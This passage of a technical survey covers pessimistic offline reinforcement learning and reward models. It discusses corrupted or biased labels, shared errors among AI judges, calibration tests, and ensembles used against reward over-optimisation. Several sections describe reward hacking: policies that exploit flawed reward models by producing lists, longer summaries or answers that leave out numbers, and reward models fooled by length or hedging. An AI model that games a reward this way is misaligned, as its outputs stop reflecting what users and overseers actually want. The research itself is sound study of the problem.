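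Suppose the analyst knows only that every option's labels may be off by as much as 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 from both scores leaves their order unchanged, so the rule again switches to B at 102 labels. The guarantee now holds, but it allows a loss of up to 0.094 + 0.4 = 0.494. In a single decision, a penalty can change the choice only if it differs between options. The ordinary LCB rule therefore already has the guarantee with the 2w term, whether or not anyone knows w.

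No other rule could do much better when the allowance for label error is the same for every option. Suppose two options each have unlimited labels that average 0.5, and each average may be off by 0.1. The true values could be 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.4 and 0.6. Choosing either option risks a loss of 0.2, and tossing a coin loses 0.1 on average in both cases.

An allowance for possible bias can again affect which option is chosen when the value of one option is known. If a clinic knows the exact value of its current treatment, it subtracts the allowance only from the estimated values of the alternatives, so it switches only when the estimated gain exceeds the possible bias.

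In a sequence of decisions, the allowance still cancels if it lowers every policy's value by the same total. Subtracting w at each step lowers every value by Hw when episodes have exactly H steps, and by w/(1 − γ) in the discounted case. The allowance can also vary with the step number and still cancel. The guarantee for PEVI gains a term of 2Hw, which is 0.4 when H = 20 and the bias is at most w = 0.01 per step.

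Subtracting the same allowance from every step can change the ranking when episodes differ in length. Suppose a short course of treatment takes 2 steps with an estimated reward of 0.5 each, and a long one takes 10 steps with 0.15 each. The totals are 1.0 and 1.5. An allowance of 0.1 per step reduces them to 0.8 and 0.5, which reverses the order. Truncation can also change the ranking, because it creates ties by setting every negative score to zero.

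### Wrong models and altered records

A model of the wrong form produces systematic error even when every label is accurate. Suppose a linear model gives drug X the features (1, 0), drug Y (0, 1) and their combination (1, 1). X is worth 0.3 and Y is worth 0.4, so the model predicts 0.7 for the combination, but the drugs interact badly and its true value is 0.2. If the data only cover each drug given alone, the penalty for the combination shrinks to zero as records accumulate, and the pessimistic rule eventually prescribes it.

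An allowance for such misspecification has a simple form. Suppose that some linear function is within ζ of the true mean reward everywhere. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the deviations in K records can shift the least-squares prediction at features φ by at most

ζ √K × √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ ),

and the true reward at φ can differ from the linear function by another ζ. The square root on the right usually falls like 1/√K, so the factor √K cancels the benefit of more data.

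In the drug example, the smallest possible ζ is 1/6. With many records split equally between X and Y, the total allowance is 0.50 for the combination, which is exactly the error, and 0.40 for Y. The scores are about 0.2 for the combination and 0 for Y, so the rule still prescribes the combination, even though the allowance makes the guarantee valid. An analyst who knows that the model was fitted to data on Y and only extrapolates to the combination could put the whole allowance on the combination, and the rule would then pick Y.

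Corruption is a harsher case because an adversary chooses the errors. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let an adversary inspect all N records and replace any εN of them. They prove that in a linear MDP with d features, no learner can guarantee a loss below the order of dHε, however large N is. This holds even if the adversary alters only rewards.

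The factor d arises because the adversary can make all its changes to the data for one state-action pair. With one feature per pair, some pair supplies at most 1/d of the dataset. In a problem with 100 pairs, altering 0.1% of the dataset can alter 10% of the labels of a pair that supplies 1% of it. In the earlier example, changing about 20 of B's 102 labels from 0 to 1 would create the entire bias, though those labels make up less than 2% of all the records.

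When the data cover every feature direction, Zhang and colleagues need no penalty, although a loss proportional to ε remains. Under partial coverage they add a term to the penalty that, for countable states and actions, is of order

H √( ε / μ(s,a) ),

leaving out factors of the dimension. With one decision and ε = 0.01, this is 0.11 for an option that supplies 90% of the data and 0.32 for one that supplies 10%. It does not shrink with N, but it does differ between options, so it can change the choice. The resulting guarantee contains √ε where the lower bound contains ε, a gap that they leave open.

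*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach beyond linear models by giving uncertain records less weight. In linear MDPs, the method's extra loss from corruption is of order d times the total corruption, divided by the number of episodes, which matches the known lower bound. If an adversary corrupts a fixed share of the episodes, the total corruption grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so the extra loss does not shrink with more data.

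### Who supplies the size of the error

Both of these methods for partial coverage take the amount of corruption as an input, but Zhang and colleagues show that a learner cannot infer this amount from the dataset. In their example, arm 1 supplies a share ε of the records, all with reward 1, and arm 2 supplies the rest, with an average reward of 1/2. Either the data are clean and arm 1 always gives reward 1, or arm 1 always gives reward 0 and an adversary has altered every one of its records. Any learner whose loss vanishes on clean data has to pick arm 1, so it loses 1/2 in the second case. Coverage is excellent in the second case, since arm 2 is the better arm and supplies 95% of the data at ε = 0.05.

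Scores from several judges do not solve the problem either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) models each judge's score as the true quality of a response plus an error. If the true quality of each response were higher by some amount h and every judge's error were lower by the same h, the scores would not change. Since h can vary from response to response, the scores cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. But an error that is the same for every response to a prompt is harmless, because it cancels when those responses are compared.

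*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) computes a lower bound on shared error without labels by counting the contradictions that several models share. This count misses shared errors that are consistent with one another. A pessimism penalty needs an upper bound, and the paper shows that upper bounds based on agreement fail when errors are correlated.

Estimating the size of the error therefore requires evidence from outside the dataset, such as labels from trusted experts, later outcomes or a program that checks answers. If experts provide 185 new labels for option B, the Hoeffding interval at δ = 0.05 has a half-width of 0.1, narrow enough to show that 0.7 is probably too high. The confidence level has its usual meaning here as long as the experts are unbiased.

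*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) applies the same idea to preference data. It combines human labels with labels from an AI judge and uses the human ones to correct the judge's bias, which works better than mixing the two without correction. The method treats human preference as the truth, so it would not remove a bias that the human raters share.

The outside signal of quality may be noisy. Afrin and Shihab show that if there is only one such signal, independent noise in it looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. If there are two signals with independent errors, taking the covariance between the two sets of estimated errors removes this false shared error. They suggest pairing different kinds of signal, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, because two similar language models may well make the same mistakes.

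### What calibration tests measure

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Two use ensembles, one uses random dropout and one uses a Bayesian linear layer. The Bayesian layer's uncertainty has the same form as PEVI's penalty, √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z is the response's feature vector and H is a matrix built from the comparisons. All four methods give an interval of r ± βu, where r is the estimated reward, u is the estimated uncertainty and β is a scaling factor.

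The paper reports calibration for two base models on RewardBench, a collection of preference comparisons. Predicted preference probabilities were off by less than 0.1 on average, and the bounds by less than 0.01. No method was best in every setting, and model size and starting from a model already tuned to predict preferences both mattered more than the choice of method.

The figure of 0.01 is limited evidence that the bounds are reliable. The measure counts an error only when a bound is too tight, so extremely wide intervals would get a perfect score. It also treats the preference labels as the truth. In the example with options A and B, an interval of 0.65 to 0.75 for B would pass because raters give B an average of 0.7. Finally, the comparisons in a benchmark are fixed, whereas policy training searches for responses that the reward model rates highly, including those it overrates. *RewardUQ*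 omits such training to study the uncertainty estimates in isolation.

Reward models show large systematic errors in tests that hold correctness fixed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 ranking. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at ranking them above incorrect ones by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a confident wrong answer higher than a hesitant one.

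It can be hard to guess whether a reward model is biased for or against a feature such as length. Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model favoured the long versions. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove a preference for length, penalised them, sometimes so heavily that a wrong answer scored higher. Adding a correction against long answers would have made these newer models worse.

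Fein and colleagues reduced biases involving length, hesitation and answer position by removing one direction per bias from the model's internal representation. This method requires knowing about a bias and building labelled examples of it. It did not work on flattery of the user or preferences for a particular language model's style.

### Ensembles and the errors their members share

Much of the practical evidence for uncertainty penalties comes from ensembles. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested them in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the true reward and labelled the comparisons in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on those labels. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree about that much.

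Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models on identical data with different random seeds, and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. When picking the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final true reward over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two pessimistic combinations did not over-optimise, meaning that the true reward never began to fall as selection became stronger. The plain mean did over-optimise when the labels were noisy.

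Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The pessimistic combinations reduced it, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model required a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replicated the problem and found that three separate reward models and one model with three output layers reduced it to a similar degree.

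*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned the reward model to be pessimistic. Removing the KL penalty improved policies trained on this model but made policies trained on the ordinary reward model much worse. Pessimism about a learned reward can therefore prevent a good deal of exploitation in practice.

However, the design of the Coste experiments favours this result. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random turns a preference probability p into 0.25 + 0.5p, which is above one half whenever p is. The flips weaken the apparent preferences without reversing them, so more data can overcome them. The experiments also use the large model as the ground truth, so its labels cannot contain the kind of bias that human raters share.

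Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary validation data. But for dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

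Ensembles benefited from this diversity. On the Reddit summaries, the response scored highest by an ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds beat the starting model's output 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. These win rates come from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, which may have shared some errors with the reward models being compared.

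Some failures appeared in every member of the ensemble. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the data. Summaries doubled in length after training for quality. After training for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy far from the labelled data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. The models would then disagree little where a penalty on disagreement would be most useful.

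A formula in Afrin and Shihab shows how misleading disagreement can be. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, then

variance of the mean error = σ² ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J ),

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

If five judges have independent errors with variance σ² = 1, the error variance of their average score is 0.2, and their expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the five scores around their average, is 0.8. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ = 0.9, these values are 0.92 and 0.08. The average score is then much less accurate, but a penalty proportional to disagreement is 90% smaller.

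Adding models to the ensemble does little about this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that as an ensemble of n reward models grows, the policy's performance approaches that of a policy trained on their expected reward, with a gap of order 1/√n. If the expected reward equals the true one, the ensemble removes the error. But if every model has the same bias, the ensemble converges to the policy that is best for the biased reward, much as extra labels of option B did in the first example.

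Current models seem to share much of their error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* cites a finding by Kohli (2026) that nine frontier judges provide only about as much independent information as two votes. In the formula above, this would correspond to a ρ of about 0.44, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.3 independent ones.

Disagreement among judges can also be a reason to keep a response. *Judging the Judges* (2026) studies a filter that drops the responses on which judges disagree most, and warns that the filter could discard a response in which one judge correctly flags a safety problem the others miss.

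### Good policies from wrong rewards

Pessimism can help even when the reward is completely wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 policies with five offline methods, including PSPI. On data from a simulated hopping robot, many of these policies did better than both the recorded behaviour and a policy that imitated it. A few did better than policies trained on the true reward.

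This happens because a pessimistic method assigns the lowest possible value to whatever the data does not cover. Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the lowest possible value is −10. A robot truly earns 0.5 per step while it hops, but the negated label is −0.5, so hopping forever is worth −5 under the labels. The recordings stop whenever the robot falls, so a pessimistic learner gives whatever comes after a fall a value of −10. Falling at the next step is then worth −0.5 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9.5. Since −5 is higher than −9.5, the learner keeps hopping even though every hop has a negative label.

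Li, Misra and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. It produces good behaviour only if the data have what they call a positive bias, meaning that among the policies that stay within the data, any that is nearly best for the wrong reward is also nearly best for the true one. Expert data have this property because the only way to stay within them is to act like the expert. Many datasets in which failures end the recording early also have it, because their long episodes are the successful ones. In effect, the people collecting the data have put information about the true reward into what is missing.

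The single-decision LCB rule has a simple version of the same property. If every reward label is zero, the rule picks the most-played arm, which works well on near-expert data.

The benefit disappears when the data contain long episodes of bad behaviour. If the recordings also included a robot standing still, with a reward of 0 at every step, the negated labels would make standing still worth 0 and hopping worth −5, so the learner would stand still. The experiments followed this pattern. In the datasets for another simulated robot, the half-cheetah, every episode has 1,000 steps, so length is unrelated to quality, and wrong rewards mostly gave results no better than imitation. Wrong rewards also gave worse results on datasets that mixed behaviour from many policies. More varied data can therefore hurt when the reward is unreliable, although wider coverage helps when the reward is correct.

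The same reasoning implies that a sufficiently pessimistic learner will avoid unsafe states with high probability, whatever the reward labels are, if the data contain only safe states and some safe policy stays within them. Li, Misra and colleagues tested this by deleting every unsafe transition from a safety benchmark and running ordinary offline methods on the rest. These methods performed comparably to the best specialised ones, except on one group of tasks where the learned policies were often unsafe.

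This kind of robustness would not have prevented the list answers that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Lists made up about 8% of the labelled answers, so a policy could write far more of them and still give only kinds of answers that appear in the data. Li, Misra and colleagues also caution that a dataset's bias can favour behaviour the user does not want, and then even the correct reward may not lead to the right behaviour. Their measure of positive bias requires running policies trained on wrong rewards and scoring them with the true reward, which a learner with only a fixed dataset and a doubtful reward model cannot do.
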